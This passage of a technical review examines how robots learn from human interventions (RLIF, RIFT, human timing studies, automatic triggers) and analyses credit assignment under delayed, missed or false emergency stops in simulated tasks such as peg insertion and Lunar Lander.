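Pronovost and colleagues describe this set geometrically. Their supervisor has only an emergency stop, which ends the episode without showing the agent a better action. The function φ(s, a) gives the probability that the supervisor presses it after action a in state s. Each policy also has a visitation distribution,

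d^π(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s, a_t = a),

which is the share of its discounted time that the policy spends taking action a in state s. The shares add up to 1. The policy's expected intervention rate is then a weighted sum,

I(d) = Σ_{s,a} d(s, a) φ(s, a).

The intervention rate is linear in d, the policy's visitation distribution, and so is task reward. If one policy's distribution is an even mix of two others, its intervention rate is the average of theirs.

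With finitely many states and actions, the possible visitation distributions form a polytope, a solid with flat sides. A linear function on a polytope reaches its minimum at a corner, along an edge or across a whole side. Pronovost and colleagues call the set where I(d) is lowest the minimal-intervention face.

To simplify the peg example, suppose that in each episode the arm either inserts the peg, hovers above the hole until time runs out, or jams the peg against the rim. Its visitation distribution is then a point in a triangle with one behaviour at each corner. If the operator stops only jams, the intervention rate falls steadily from the jamming corner to zero on the opposite edge, which is the minimal-intervention face. This edge runs from always inserting the peg to always hovering, so an arm that never succeeds can still avoid every penalty. If the operator also stops the arm for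 hovering, the face shrinks to the insertion corner.

Informativeness is how tightly a supervisor's pattern of interventions narrows the set of intervention-free policies to those that do the task well. Pronovost and colleagues quantify part of this. If no two distributions on the face differ by more than ε in task reward, then every policy there is within ε of the best one. That best policy may still be poor. For example, if a supervisor stopped the arm whenever the peg came near the hole, no policy on the face would succeed.

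More data from the same supervisor won't shrink the face, because it only makes the estimate of φ more precise. Pronovost and colleagues prove that if the face contains at least two distributions, any rule for choosing one will choose wrongly for some task reward. They compare the chosen distribution with another on the face, find an action whose frequency differs between the two, and define a reward on that action alone that favours the other distribution. For example, a rule that always preferred insertion to hovering would be wrong if the arm's job was to hold the peg ready above the hole. The learner therefore needs information about the task from a source other than the interventions.

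### Maximum entropy with zero reward

Although RLIF's reward doesn't distinguish between policies on the face, its learning algorithm, RLPD, does. RLPD builds on soft actor-critic, a 2018 algorithm that adds an entropy bonus to the reward. Entropy measures how randomly a policy chooses its actions. It is log n for a choice among n equally likely actions, and 0 if the policy always takes the same one. A bonus with a small weight has little effect when policies differ in how many penalties they collect, but policies on the face don't differ in this, so the bonus determines which of them the algorithm selects.

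Suppose that some policy avoids interventions altogether. An action is admissible in a state if such a policy can take it there. The sideways command at step 20 is inadmissible if it might lead to an unavoidable takeover, even though nobody intervenes when it is issued. Perfect credit assignment identifies all the inadmissible actions but can contribute nothing more. A learner that avoids those actions also avoids the states they lead to, and among the actions and states that remain, every step earns a reward of 0.

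Pronovost and colleagues prove that as the weight on entropy approaches zero, RLIF's best policy approaches the maximum-entropy reinforcement learning solution to this smaller problem with zero reward. In that limit, RLIF learns to act as randomly as it can without triggering an intervention.

The bonus includes entropy at future steps, so it also favours states where many actions are acceptable. An arm in open space can move in almost any direction without alarming the operator. Once the peg is at the mouth of a hole with 1.5 mm of tolerance, nearly every command except a straight push is risky, so the bonus favours hovering in open space rather than inserting the peg.

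The operator's actions in the replay buffer don't change this ideal result, because the eight steps in which the operator freed the peg earn 0, the same as eight steps of hovering would. In practice learning is imperfect, and the recordings can still help because a learned critic tends to be more accurate where it has data.

### A lander that never lands

Pronovost and colleagues show the problem in Lunar Lander, a standard simulated task in which the agent fires a small craft's engines to land it on a pad. They plotted an expert's flights, looked for states the expert never entered, and wrote a supervisor that stops the craft only if it enters one of them, for example by descending too fast close to the ground.

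The RLIF agent avoided the emergency stops for descending too fast by staying away from the ground. Separate training runs also produced quite different behaviour, as one would expect if many policies earn the same reward. A milder version of the same result appeared with a different supervisor in Half Cheetah, where a two-legged figure has to run. The RLIF agent bounced up and down while moving slowly forward.

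Their version of RLIF is simpler than the 2023 system. The supervisor never takes over, so the buffer contains no human corrections, and the learner is soft actor-critic without RLPD's additions. The experiments therefore test only what the penalty can teach. The full system, which also learns from a person's steering, might have learned to land. In the model, φ also depends only on the current state and action. A real person might lose patience with a craft that had hovered for two minutes, and φ can't represent this unless the state includes the time.

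### RIFT: staying close to a prior policy

Robots rarely begin training under supervision with no skills at all. Someone has usually cloned a policy from demonstrations or trained one in simulation, and that prior policy contains information about the task. Pronovost and colleagues use it in a method they call residual intervention fine-tuning (RIFT), which looks for the policy π that maximises

E Σ_t γ^t [−φ(s_t, a_t) − ω KL(π(s_t) ‖ π₀(s_t))].

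The first part is the intervention penalty. In the second part, π₀ is the prior policy, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much the new policy's action probabilities in a state differ from the prior's. The divergence is zero when the two are the same. The weight ω sets the balance between the two parts, and at ω = 0 only RLIF's penalty remains.

For a small ω, the penalty still pushes the policy onto the minimal-intervention face, and the second part then selects the point on that face closest to the prior. Pronovost and colleagues prove that this is the same as maximum-entropy learning on the smaller problem with log π₀(a|s), instead of zero, as the reward. An admissible action therefore gets a higher reward the more likely the prior was to choose it.

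The difference is easy to calculate for the simplified peg task if the robot makes one random choice at the start of each episode. Suppose the prior inserts the peg half the time and jams it 40 per cent of the time.

| Behaviour | Operator stops it? | Prior policy | RLIF | RIFT, small ω |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserts the peg | No | 50% | 50% | 83% |
| Hovers | No | 10% | 50% | 17% |
| Jams the peg | Yes | 40% | 0% | 0% |

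Both methods eliminate jams. RLIF's policy then inserts and hovers equally often, and its success rate is no better than before. RIFT's policy keeps the prior's five-to-one ratio of inserting to hovering.

RIFT trains the policy with residual Q-learning, a 2023 method for adding a new reward to an existing policy. The critic learns only the change that the new reward makes. The method needs the prior's action probabilities but not the reward it was trained on, which is convenient because a cloned policy was trained without one.

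RIFT's theoretical guarantees are weaker than the table suggests. If the prior is not already on the face, RIFT's ideal policy has a strictly lower intervention rate than the prior at any positive ω. The guarantee for the task is weaker. Pronovost and colleagues prove that if log π₀ is within ε of the true task reward for every admissible action, RIFT's average task reward per step is within 2ε + log|A| of the best on the face, where |A| is the number of actions. With four actions, log|A| is about 1.39, which is more than the range of a reward between 0 and 1. The log|A| term disappears only if both policies are also rewarded for entropy. The case for RIFT therefore depends mainly on experiments.

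### How much the prior helps

In most of the experiments, the simulated supervisor judged with Q*, the value function of an optimal policy trained on the true reward. It stopped the agent if

Q*(s, π*(s)) − Q*(s, a) > B.

The threshold B controls how informative the interventions are. On Lunar Lander, Pronovost and colleagues set B to 1 for highly informative interventions, 3 for medium and 5 for low. They cloned prior policies of varying skill from the optimal policy's demonstrations. They also ran the comparison on Half Cheetah and on Bipedal Walker, a simulated two-legged robot.

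RIFT did better than RLIF on all three tasks. The gap was widest when the interventions were least informative and the prior was good, as the theory predicts. On Lunar Lander, with a prior that succeeded about half the time, RLIF lost the prior's skill and needed highly informative interventions to succeed. In two sets of baseline runs, before the tests of delay and noise, RLIF succeeded in 62 and 66 per cent of episodes (95 per cent confidence intervals of ±16 and ±18 points), while RIFT succeeded in 99 per cent both times.

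RIFT doesn't need a precisely tuned ω. It performed close to its best across one or two orders of magnitude of ω, and still matched or beat RLIF across a much wider range. The best ω was lower when interventions were more informative, since less then depended on the prior.

RIFT also landed the craft under the supervisor that intervenes only on fast descents near the ground. When the supervisor instead monitored the craft's horizontal motion or position, some RIFT agents crashed, because no rule penalised hitting the ground and the prior wasn't good enough to prevent it.

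Pronovost and colleagues then moved the forbidden region to cover descents that the expert makes, so copying the expert would now trigger stops. The RIFT agents came down more slowly than either the expert or the prior, and some circled back to try again after missing the first attempt. This is good evidence that RIFT does more than hold the agent near its starting behaviour.

The most careful test uses a prior that should not help. Pronovost and colleagues trained it from scratch on the intervention penalty alone, with an entropy bonus, so it contained no information beyond what the interventions already supplied. It succeeded in nearly half its episodes, about as often as the cloned prior on Lunar Lander, but RIFT left its success rate almost unchanged. A prior's success rate is therefore a poor guide to how much it will help RIFT. The benefit depends on whether the prior has learned something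 about the task from a source other than the interventions.

RIFT needed some adjustments to train stably. If the critic treated an emergency stop as the true end of the episode, the stop cut off all later rewards, so the agent learned to avoid stops above all else, even with the penalty set to zero. Pronovost and colleagues therefore let the critic bootstrap from the state after the stop, as if the episode had continued. On Half Cheetah, they also had to replace the prior's action probabilities with a simpler distribution centred on its preferred action, because performance otherwise collapsed.

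None of these experiments had a human supervisor. Pronovost and colleagues say they wanted to control the pattern of interventions exactly, which is hard to do with people. That is a reasonable way to test the geometry, but it doesn't show whether RIFT is useful in practice. Training lasted 2.5 million steps, and at the peg arm's ten commands a second, a person would have to watch for 69 hours.

### When avoiding interventions is enough

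The lander that avoids the ground doesn't contradict Theorem 6.3. The theorem requires the supervisor to react to every mistake larger than δ, wherever it occurs, and a supervisor that watches only for fast descents ignores everything that happens at altitude.

The supervisor with threshold B is closer to the one in the theorem, where B corresponds to δ. The bound still applies to this supervisor, but it is too loose to guarantee a landing. With γ = 0.99 and ε near 1, the extra term is about 100 points at B = 1 and 500 at B = 5, while an episode counts as a successful landing if it scores 200.

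Even a fairly strict supervisor can let an agent waste an entire episode, because the theorem's supervisor judges one action at a time. Suppose the only task reward is 1 for inserting the peg, and the arm is in a position from which the reference policy would earn a discounted 0.9. If the arm hovers for one step, the reference policy could still insert the peg one step later, so hovering has a value of 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891, which is only 0.009 lower. A supervisor with a tolerance of 0.05 allows this step and, for the same reason, every later step of hovering. The arm can therefore spend the whole episode hovering without inserting the peg or receiving a penalty. The bound allows this because its extra term can be as large as 5, although no policy can earn more than 1 on this task.

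With a tolerance of 0.005, the supervisor would intervene at the first step of hovering, and the penalty would teach the arm to proceed with the insertion. For the penalty alone to teach insertion, the operator therefore has to intervene when the arm delays as well as when it jams.

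## When and how people intervene

How people supervise robots determines whether an operator stops a hovering arm as readily as a jammed one. RLIF's simulated supervisor follows a fixed rule, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that real people may behave differently. Teegavarapu and colleagues recorded real people to see how they behave.

Eight participants, all familiar with steering robots remotely, each supervised a simulated arm on three pick-and-place and assembly tasks. The 24 training runs produced about 2,000 episodes and 200,000 steps, and people controlled the arm for about 40,000 of those steps. The arm learned with HIL-SERL, so it had a task reward and no intervention penalty. Participants watched one camera view of the workspace and one of the gripper, and took over with a 3D mouse. The arm's starting position and the goal stayed the same throughout each task to reduce variation.

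### Scoring each moment

To judge what people were reacting to, Teegavarapu and colleagues needed a measure of how well the arm was doing at every step. For each task, they trained a reference policy π* on the task reward until it performed well, along with its value functions V*(s) and Q*(s, a). The only reward is for success, so a state's value depends on how many steps away success is:

V*(s) ≈ γ^d(s),

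where d(s) is the number of steps the reference policy would need. With γ = 0.99, a state 20 steps from success has a value of about 0.82, and one 70 steps away about 0.49.

They used these functions to compare two possible triggers for a takeover. One is the quality of the robot's current action, measured by the ratio Q*(s, a)/Q*(s, a*), where a* is the reference policy's action. The other is recent progress, measured by V*(s_t) − V*(s_{t−k}), the change in value over the last k steps.

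The action ratio was nearly the same when people intervened as at other times. Progress distinguished the two much better, because people tended to take over after the value had levelled off or fallen. This held for every participant and every task.

Part of the reason is that, as with the hovering arm, each wasted step lowers the value by only 1 per cent. No single action looks bad, but a person watching can see that the arm is making no progress.

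The result has at least two explanations. People may judge progress over time, as Teegavarapu and colleagues conclude, or they may spot a single mistake and take a moment to react. In the peg episode, the mistake came at step 20 and the takeover at step 30. By step 29 the arm was just pressing on the rim, so its action at that step would reveal little about what the operator objected to. Under either explanation, the step RLIF penalises is often not the one that prompted the takeover.

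The study's procedure may also have influenced the result. Participants intervened when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If they were instructed to do this, the instruction partly explains the finding that they responded to poor progress.

### A supervisor that watches progress

Teegavarapu and colleagues turned the finding into a simulated supervisor. Its probability of intervening at time t is

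- p₁, if V*(s_t) − V*(s_{t−k}) < δ
- p₀, otherwise.

They tried windows of 1 to 32 steps and thresholds from −0.5 to 0.5, and kept the pair that best predicted the human data. They used the same window (k = 9) and threshold (δ = −0.158) for all tasks and participants.

The negative threshold is surprising for a model of stalled progress. A hovering arm makes zero progress, which is above the threshold of −0.158, so the fitted model does not predict an intervention. It predicts one only when the value falls by more than 0.158 in nine steps. From a value of 0.5, that drop is equivalent to going from 69 steps away from success to 107. Normal motion could hardly cause this in nine steps, but dropping the object or an error in the learned value function could. The study does not establish how reliably people interrupt an arm that is only wasting time.

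The model was then tested on human data that had not been used to fit it. Precision is the share of the model's predicted interventions that were real, and recall is the share of real interventions that it predicted. The random rule intervenes as often as people did, so its precision shows that people intervened in about 84 of every 1,000 moments. The last two columns follow from that rate.

| Rule | Precision | Recall | Moments flagged per 1,000 | Interventions caught, out of 84 |
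|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.084 | 0.084 | 84 | 7 |
| Poor current action | 0.114 | 0.449 | 331 | 38 |
| Poor recent progress | 0.175 | 0.606 | 290 | 51 |

The progress rule is better on both measures but still predicts interventions poorly. More than four in five of its predictions are false alarms, and it misses two in five interventions. Its precision is low partly because the test is strict. If a person lets a robot arm struggle for ten steps and then takes over, a rule that flags all ten steps correctly detects the problem but is counted as raising nine false alarms. The comparison may also favour the progress rule, since Teegavarapu and colleagues describe tuning only that rule on human data.

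RLIF's simulated supervisor follows the current-action rule, so that row of the table shows how far real people are from the simulated supervisor. In the simulations, the supervisor intervened after 95 per cent of bad actions and 5 per cent of acceptable ones. The table implies that people intervened at about 11 per cent of the moments the rule flags and 7 per cent of the rest. The theory in *RLIF* requires only a consistent difference between the two rates and unlimited data, but a small difference takes far more data to detect. If steps were independent, telling 11 per cent from 7 would take about 700 times as many steps as telling 95 from 5 with the same confidence. Steps in an episode are not independent, so this is a rough guide, but it suggests that the simulations gave RLIF a much cleaner signal than a person would.

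### What people expect the robot to do

RLIF's simulated supervisor also sees the robot's next action before deciding whether to allow it. A person beside a real arm sees a motor command only once the arm moves. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, build a model of intervention around this difference. Their supervisor compares the action they would take themselves with what they expect the robot to do. If a_h is the human's own action and π̂ is the human's mental model of the robot, the probability of intervening is

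Φ(Q(s, a_h) − E[Q(s, a′)] − c),

where the average E is over the actions a′ that π̂ predicts, and c is the effort of intervening. The function Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. It gives 0.5 at zero and rises smoothly on either side, and a model that uses it in this way is called a probit model.

With c = 3, a person intervenes with probability Φ(−1), or 16 per cent, if their own action is worth 2 points more than the one they expect the agent to take. If it is worth 5 points more, the probability is Φ(2), or 98 per cent. Korkmaz and Bıyık give the example of a robot arm moving quickly towards a jar on the edge of a counter. A person is more likely to step in if the jar is glass than if it is plastic, because the expected action would be worse.

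The robot doesn't have the true Q that the formula uses, so Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that people choose actions with probability proportional to exp(Q). The difference in Q between two actions then equals the difference in their log probabilities under the human's policy. The program can therefore learn the human's policy and mental model together from when people intervene and what they do. Steps without an intervention also help, because they suggest that the expected action was good enough.

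In a test of the model, ten people supervised a real robot arm as it put an eight-sided block through a matching hole. They first watched three attempts so they could learn what the robot could do, and were not told how often to intervene. They intervened 30 to 40 per cent of the time. The model predicted interventions better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds, and better than always predicting that nobody would intervene. The second baseline is easy to beat, because it would be right only 60 to 70 per cent of the time here.

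MILE's decision rule uses only the current state, and Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that it misses people who wait to see how a failure develops before taking over. (In most of their experiments the state includes the three previous steps, but this is still a short memory.) They also assume that people accurately predict what the robot will do, which is doubtful. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) cite their earlier experiment, in which people tended to intervene sooner, and sometimes unnecessarily, when a robot looked more competent. If the same happens during training, a robot that starts to look capable could be penalised for behaviour that people tolerated earlier.

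Wang and colleagues also predict when people will correct a robot. They use the robot's whole path so far and seven features of its motion, such as its distance from the goal and how directly it is heading there. Timing helped them infer the person's goal from the start of a correction, but added little to a precise estimate of it once they knew where the person had let go. Timing therefore seems to carry some information about the task, but much less than a full description of it.

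*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) has the largest sample, with 876 corrections from 120 people. It compares two accounts of how people value the robot's behaviour before they step in. The value either falls steadily until the intervention or rises to a peak and then falls. Value functions trained on the run-up to the intervention were good at forecasting corrections. Adding what people did after stepping in also gave good results for people outside the training data. Both accounts assume a decline just before the intervention, which fits the pattern in the smaller study by Teegavarapu and colleagues. However, the robot in Wang and Fitzgerald's study followed a planned path, so the data don't show how people respond to a robot that is learning.

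### Triggers that replace the supervisor

If people step in when progress falters, a program could watch for the same thing and spare them some of the work. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, built one for real robot arms. It begins with a value function trained on recorded episodes. In a successful episode, the target value rises evenly from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, and in a failed episode it stays at 0. The program then calculates a risk score from the last eight changes in value:

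R_t = (1 − V_t) Σ_{i=0}^{7} 0.9^i (0.005 − ΔV_{t−i}).

Here ΔV is the change in value at one step, and 0.005 is the least progress per step that counts as healthy. Each step that falls short raises the score R_t, and recent steps count most. A neural network learns to predict R_t, and the program intervenes when σ(R_t) reaches 0.5, where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Since σ(0) is 0.5, this happens whenever the predicted score is zero or higher. In practice, the weighted average of recent progress has then dropped to 0.005 per step or less. An arm that hovers at a constant value would trigger an intervention, although the rule that Teegavarapu and colleagues fitted to people would let it continue.

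When the trigger fires, a recovery policy steers the arm towards a promising state from an earlier episode, and a person can still take over if that fails. Across five tasks, Deng and colleagues report an average success rate of 88 per cent, compared with 81 per cent for HIL-SERL alone, while the share of steps under human control fell from 34.3 to 14.6 per cent. The program clearly took over much of the human's work, but these results don't show that it intervened when a person would have.

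Their accuracy score for the trigger doesn't show this either. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.88 out of 1, but it was calculated against labels from a fixed rule that marks declines, plateaus and sudden drops in the value curve. It therefore measures how well the network learned that rule. Against real takeovers, the progress rule of Teegavarapu and colleagues has an F1 of only about 0.27.

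*UniIntervene++*, a follow-up by the same group, found a smaller benefit. On a partly different set of tasks, the original trigger and HIL-SERL both averaged 83.67 per cent success, though the trigger still reduced human control from 54.03 to 18.84 per cent of steps. The human-control figures for two of the tasks are identical to the original ones, so the test may not have been entirely new. *UniIntervene++* attributes the remaining need for people partly to the recovery behaviour, which is fixed before training and may not cover the failures of a changing policy. The new system learns during training when to help, and regularly lets the robot try alone.

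### What people do once in control

RLIF gives every human step the maximum reward of 0, which would be harmless if people usually steered well. Teegavarapu and colleagues measured this by comparing how long the robot would need to finish after the human's action with how long it would need after the reference policy's action:

suboptimality = n(s, a) / n(s, a*),

where n is the number of steps to success if the reference policy acts from then on. A score of 1 is perfect. The average was 3.16 for actions during takeovers and 1.91 for actions in ordinary demonstrations.

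The difference may be real, but 3.16 is hard to take literally. If the best action leaves 20 steps to go, a score of 3.16 means that the human's action leaves 63, and a single small motion rarely adds that many steps. The average may reflect moments close to success, where leaving three steps instead of one is enough to triple the ratio. It may also reflect errors in Q*, which is likely to be least reliable in states the reference policy seldom visits. Takeovers also start in harder states than demonstrations do, so the two averages don't compare human performance under the same conditions.

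A measure that is easier to interpret scores each takeover as a whole, dividing the reduction in steps to success by the length of the takeover. If the peg is 12 steps from insertion when the operator takes over at step 30, and 7 steps away when the operator lets go after step 37, the takeover has gained 5 steps in 8 and scores 0.63. In the study, 83.0 per cent of takeover segments scored below 1, the reference policy's pace, and 30.1 per cent scored below zero, meaning they left the robot further from success.

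The human's action had a higher Q* than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of corrections, depending on the participant. The low end is barely better than chance. RLIF's simulated supervisor, by contrast, intervenes mainly when its own action is better. HG-DAgger would copy many of the humans' poor actions, and RLIF would give them the same reward as good ones.

These measurements assume the reference value function is correct, although it reflects only one way of doing the task. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people sometimes grasped an object from the left when the trained policy preferred the right. Both can work, but the reference value may fall halfway through a grasp from the left. Some of the 30.1 per cent could therefore be sensible moves towards a different solution. All eight participants also had experience steering robots, and newcomers might do worse.

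### How a simulated supervisor can reverse a comparison

Researchers usually develop these methods with simulated supervisors, because human studies are slow. The supervisor determines which states the robot visits and which corrections and penalties it learns from, so a method can do well because the supervisor happens to suit it.

Teegavarapu and colleagues had four people supervise six learning methods on two simulated tasks, for 48 training runs in all. The methods were RLIF, HG-DAgger, HIL-SERL, a combination of reinforcement learning and imitation learning, and two versions of their own method, which gives a bonus to human steps. They ranked the methods by final success, then repeated the comparison with three simulated supervisors. One intervened based on progress, one based on the current action, and one at random, as often as people do. All three made corrections using a policy that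 succeeded roughly 50 to 70 per cent of the time.

They measured agreement with the human ranking by Spearman's rank correlation. For six methods, this is 1 − D/35, where D is the sum of the squared differences in rank. Swapping two neighbours gives 0.94, and a complete reversal gives −1. The ranking under the progress supervisor scored 1.0, so it matched the human ranking exactly. The other two agreed less well. HIL-SERL did better with random interventions than with the supervisor that judges actions. That supervisor favoured HG-DAgger, probably because it tends to step in exactly where it has a better action to offer, which is ideal for a method that learns by copying.

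The perfect match is weaker evidence than it would be if every order were equally likely, in which case it would happen by chance once in 720 times. Some of the methods are closely related, and the order of RLIF and HIL-SERL means little because both failed to learn within the training budget when people supervised them. Results from four people on two tasks also can't establish that the progress supervisor would rank other methods correctly. The test does show that changing only the timing of simulated interventions can change which method looks better.

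This affects how much weight earlier comparisons deserve, because each shows what a method can do when its assumptions about the supervisor are correct. Luo and colleagues tested RLIF with a supervisor whose timing provides exactly the information RLIF relies on. Korkmaz and Bıyık generated their simulated interventions with MILE's own model, and MILE outperformed RLIF on most tasks.

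## How blame spreads back from the penalised step

People tend to take over some time after a mistake, often once progress has stalled. RLIF therefore rarely penalises the step where the mistake happened, and the critic has to propagate the penalty back to it by bootstrapping. A short chain of states shows how well this works.

### A slip three steps before the penalty

Suppose the arm starts in state P, a safe position near the hole. It can wait there or approach the hole, which takes it to A. At A it can move correctly, after which nobody intervenes, or it can slip. A slip leads to C, then D, then E, and the operator takes control after the arm's step out of E. That step earns −1 and all others earn 0. The discount γ is 0.9. The value after the takeover is 0, meaning that no further penalties or rewards for success follow.

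| Step | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Out of E | −1 + 0.9 × 0 | −1 |
| D to E | 0 + 0.9 × (−1) | −0.9 |
| C to D | 0 + 0.9 × (−0.9) | −0.81 |
| A to C (the slip) | 0 + 0.9 × (−0.81) | −0.729 |
| Correct move at A | 0 + 0.9 × 0 | 0 |

At A, the slip is worth −0.729 and the correct move 0, so the policy learns to move correctly. Bootstrapping carries the penalty back to the true mistake, even though the penalised step comes three steps later. In the worst order of updates, this takes four rounds.

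The step out of E carries more blame than the slip, but this doesn't affect the arm's choices, because a policy only compares actions available in the same state. At C, D and E, only one action is available. The same reasoning applies to steps 21 to 29 of the peg episode if no command could have freed the peg. With RLIF's own discount of 0.99, the sideways command at step 20 would have a value of about −0.91, while a command that kept the peg centred would have a value near 0.

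### Learning to stay away

The problem arises one step earlier, at P, where the arm can learn to stay away from the hole before it learns not to slip. If the arm still slips half the time at A, the value of A is 0.5 × (−0.729) + 0.5 × 0 = −0.3645. Approaching from P is then worth 0.9 × (−0.3645) = −0.328, while waiting is worth 0.

The arm need not stay away from A permanently, because the replay buffer still holds earlier steps from A and the learner can use them to keep improving the policy there. If the arm slips with probability p, the value of approaching A is −0.656p, which rises to 0 as p falls to 0. But it never rises above 0, so the penalty alone never makes returning better than staying away, and the arm gathers no new experience at A while it is away.

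Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *GAINS*, saw a decline that fits this pattern. They ran RLIF on a simulated cabinet-opening task, where people decided when to intervene and a trained policy supplied the corrections. For about 3,000 steps, RLIF with only the intervention penalty performed about as well as a version that also received a reward for success and a penalty for safety violations, but then it rapidly got worse. Zhang and colleagues attributed this to the agent learning mainly to avoid interventions, with nothing to guide it towards the goal.

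If a task reward of 1 is added for the correct move at A, approaching is worth 0.9 × (0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.729) = 0.122, which is better than waiting. Approaching remains the better choice until the arm slips more than 58 per cent of the time.

### An operator who reacts late

Now the arm can either steer back on course at D or carry on to E. If the operator steps in only after E, steering back is worth 0 and carrying on is worth −0.9, so the arm can learn to steer back.

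A late operator removes that difference. Suppose the operator objects to the slip but reacts slowly, and takes control only after the arm's step out of D, whatever the arm does there. Recovering and carrying on then both score −1. The slip still gets its share of blame, now −0.81, so the arm can learn not to slip. But the penalty gives it no reason to recover rather than carry on, which matters while it still slips or if something else knocks it off course.

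A late intervention does more damage if the arm recovers into a state that it also visits on good attempts. In this state, G, the peg is above the hole and on course. A correct move at A leads straight to G. After a slip, the arm reaches G through C, and the operator, reacting late, takes control on the step out of G. The operator does not intervene if the arm comes straight to G.

The critic has no record of how the arm got to G. If half the visits follow a slip, the critic averages −1 and 0 and assigns G a value of −0.5. The correct move at A then has a value of 0.9 × (−0.5) = −0.45. The slip, which reaches G one step later, has a value of 0.9 × 0.9 × (−0.5) = −0.405. The critic therefore ranks the slip above the correct move, although the slip's true value is −0.81 and the correct move's is 0. The ranking stays wrong at any slip rate above zero, because the longer route discounts the same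 penalty one more time.

### Which errors go away with more data

The example with G combines delay with a critic that lacks part of the history. It helps to distinguish these two problems from each other, and from plain inconsistency and a shortage of data, because their remedies differ.

A delay moves the label some steps later. If the critic's state contains enough history to show that a takeover is coming, bootstrapping can still carry the blame back to the slip, as it does in the chain. But more data won't show which actions during the delay were good, because none of them affected the penalty.

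The delay can vary with how quickly the robot's errors accumulate. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026), which builds on HG-DAgger, models an operator who steps in once the accumulated error reaches a threshold. If the threshold is 6, the operator takes over after two steps when an arm adds 3 units of error per step, and after twelve when it adds half a unit. Under this model, the penalty comes soon after a gross mistake but long after the start of a slow drift, which is already harder to trace.

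An inconsistent operator takes over on one occasion but not on another for the same behaviour. If the operator lets half of all slips pass at random, the slip in the chain is worth about −0.36 instead of −0.729. The ranking of the two actions at A doesn't change, so enough data will average the inconsistency out. Drifting standards are harder to handle because the replay buffer mixes labels from different periods. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, suspected that trainers expect more as an agent improves, but had not tested this experimentally.

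Zhang and colleagues measured how consistently operators time their interventions. Two operators watched 100 videos of failures by π₀, a large pretrained robot policy, across 52 tasks. They watched each video five times and marked when they would intervene. For both operators, more than half of the interventions differed in timing by more than 10 frames, a third of a second. For the less consistent operator, 39 per cent differed by 20 to 50 frames and 13 per cent by more than 100 frames, or over 3.3 seconds. The peg arm receives ten commands a second, so a difference of over 3.3 seconds spans more than 33 steps. The operators were watching recordings and knew what was coming by the second viewing, so live supervision could be more or less consistent.

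Even a perfectly consistent person's interventions can depend on history. Wang and colleagues conclude from their correction data that people decide whether to intervene based on the robot's path so far as well as its current state. For example, an operator may consistently tolerate one failed push at the hole but not three. A critic that receives only the latest image cannot distinguish the first push from the third, and more data makes its average more precise but not correct. Adding recent steps to the state can help if they go back far enough to cover what the person reacted to.

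Finally, the learner has few examples. The peg episode contains one −1 among 44 steps, and the critic, a neural network, has to generalise from it. A camera image with the peg 4 mm off centre looks much like one with the peg centred, so some of the blame for the bad position will also fall on the good one. Errors also spread back with the blame, so if the critic's value at E is wrong by 0.3, the slip's value is wrong by 0.22.

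### What late stops do to a lander

Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, tested delayed interventions on Lunar Lander. Their simulated supervisor pressed the emergency stop a fixed number of steps after the craft took an inadequate action, or on the final step if the episode ended sooner. They compared RLIF with RIFT, which also draws the learned policy towards a prior policy. The table gives the percentage of successful landings, with 95 per cent confidence intervals for RLIF.

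| Delay (steps) | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62 ± 16 | 99 |
| 4 | 46 ± 21 | 99 |
| 8 | 27 ± 25 | 100 |
| 12 | 44 ± 19 | 99 |
| 16 | 39 ± 20 | 99 |
| 20 | 35 ± 27 | 99 |
| 32 | 1 ± 2 | 99 |
| 64 | 2 ± 3 | 99 |

RLIF gets worse with delay. Its performance clearly collapses at 32 steps, but the intervals for delays of 4 to 20 steps overlap too much to show a steady decline.

Discounting can't account for it, because at a discount of 0.99, a penalty that arrives 32 steps late still has 72 per cent of its size. Pronovost and colleagues blame credit assignment in general, and the chain suggests two ways it could go wrong. First, nothing the craft does during the delay can prevent the stop, so good and bad corrections look equally bad. Second, if the craft makes a mistake shortly before touching down, the stop comes on its last step and the penalty falls on the landing itself. An agent trained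 on such labels could learn to stay in the air, but nobody has checked whether the failed RLIF agents did that.

RIFT lands almost every time, whatever the delay. It is unclear how much the late penalties contribute, because the delay test results don't include the prior policy's own success rate. A fixed delay is also easier to handle than a human's, which varies from one intervention to the next.

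### Missed stops and false alarms

Pronovost and colleagues also made the supervisor unreliable in two ways. In one test, the supervisor missed a share of the steps that deserved a stop. In the other, it pressed the button for no reason. They quote false alarms as the chance of at least one in a whole flight,

1 − (1 − p)^T,

where p is the chance per step and T is the approximate length of a successful flight. Success rates are again percentages.

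| Error rate | RLIF, missed stops | RIFT, missed stops | RLIF, false alarms | RIFT, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66 | 99 | 66 | 99 |
| 20% | 63 | 99 | 63 | 99 |
| 40% | 58 | 99 | 58 | 97 |
| 60% | 56 | 99 | 56 | 95 |
| 80% | 31 | 99 | 47 | 92 |
| 90% | 45 | 99 | 67 | 91 |
| 95% | 53 | 97 | 38 | 85 |
| 98% | 34 | 98 | 43 | 78 |
| 99% | 20 | 95 | 59 | 61 |

If the supervisor misses a share m of the bad steps, the expected penalty for a bad step shrinks from −1 to −(1 − m), but the actions keep the same order. A craft that behaves badly for 20 steps in a row gives the supervisor 20 chances to react, so even at a miss rate of 95 per cent, the supervisor still stops it about 64 per cent of the time. A high miss rate therefore resembles a delay of random length. When the supervisor misses 99 steps in 100, RLIF's success rate falls to 20 per cent, while RIFT's barely changes.

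False alarms cost data as well as accuracy, because each one ends the flight and hides everything that would have followed. RIFT drops from 99 to 61 per cent at the highest rate, where its result is no better than RLIF's. (Pronovost and colleagues write that RIFT still improves significantly on RLIF under such noise. That holds at 98 per cent but not at 99, where the intervals overlap almost completely.)

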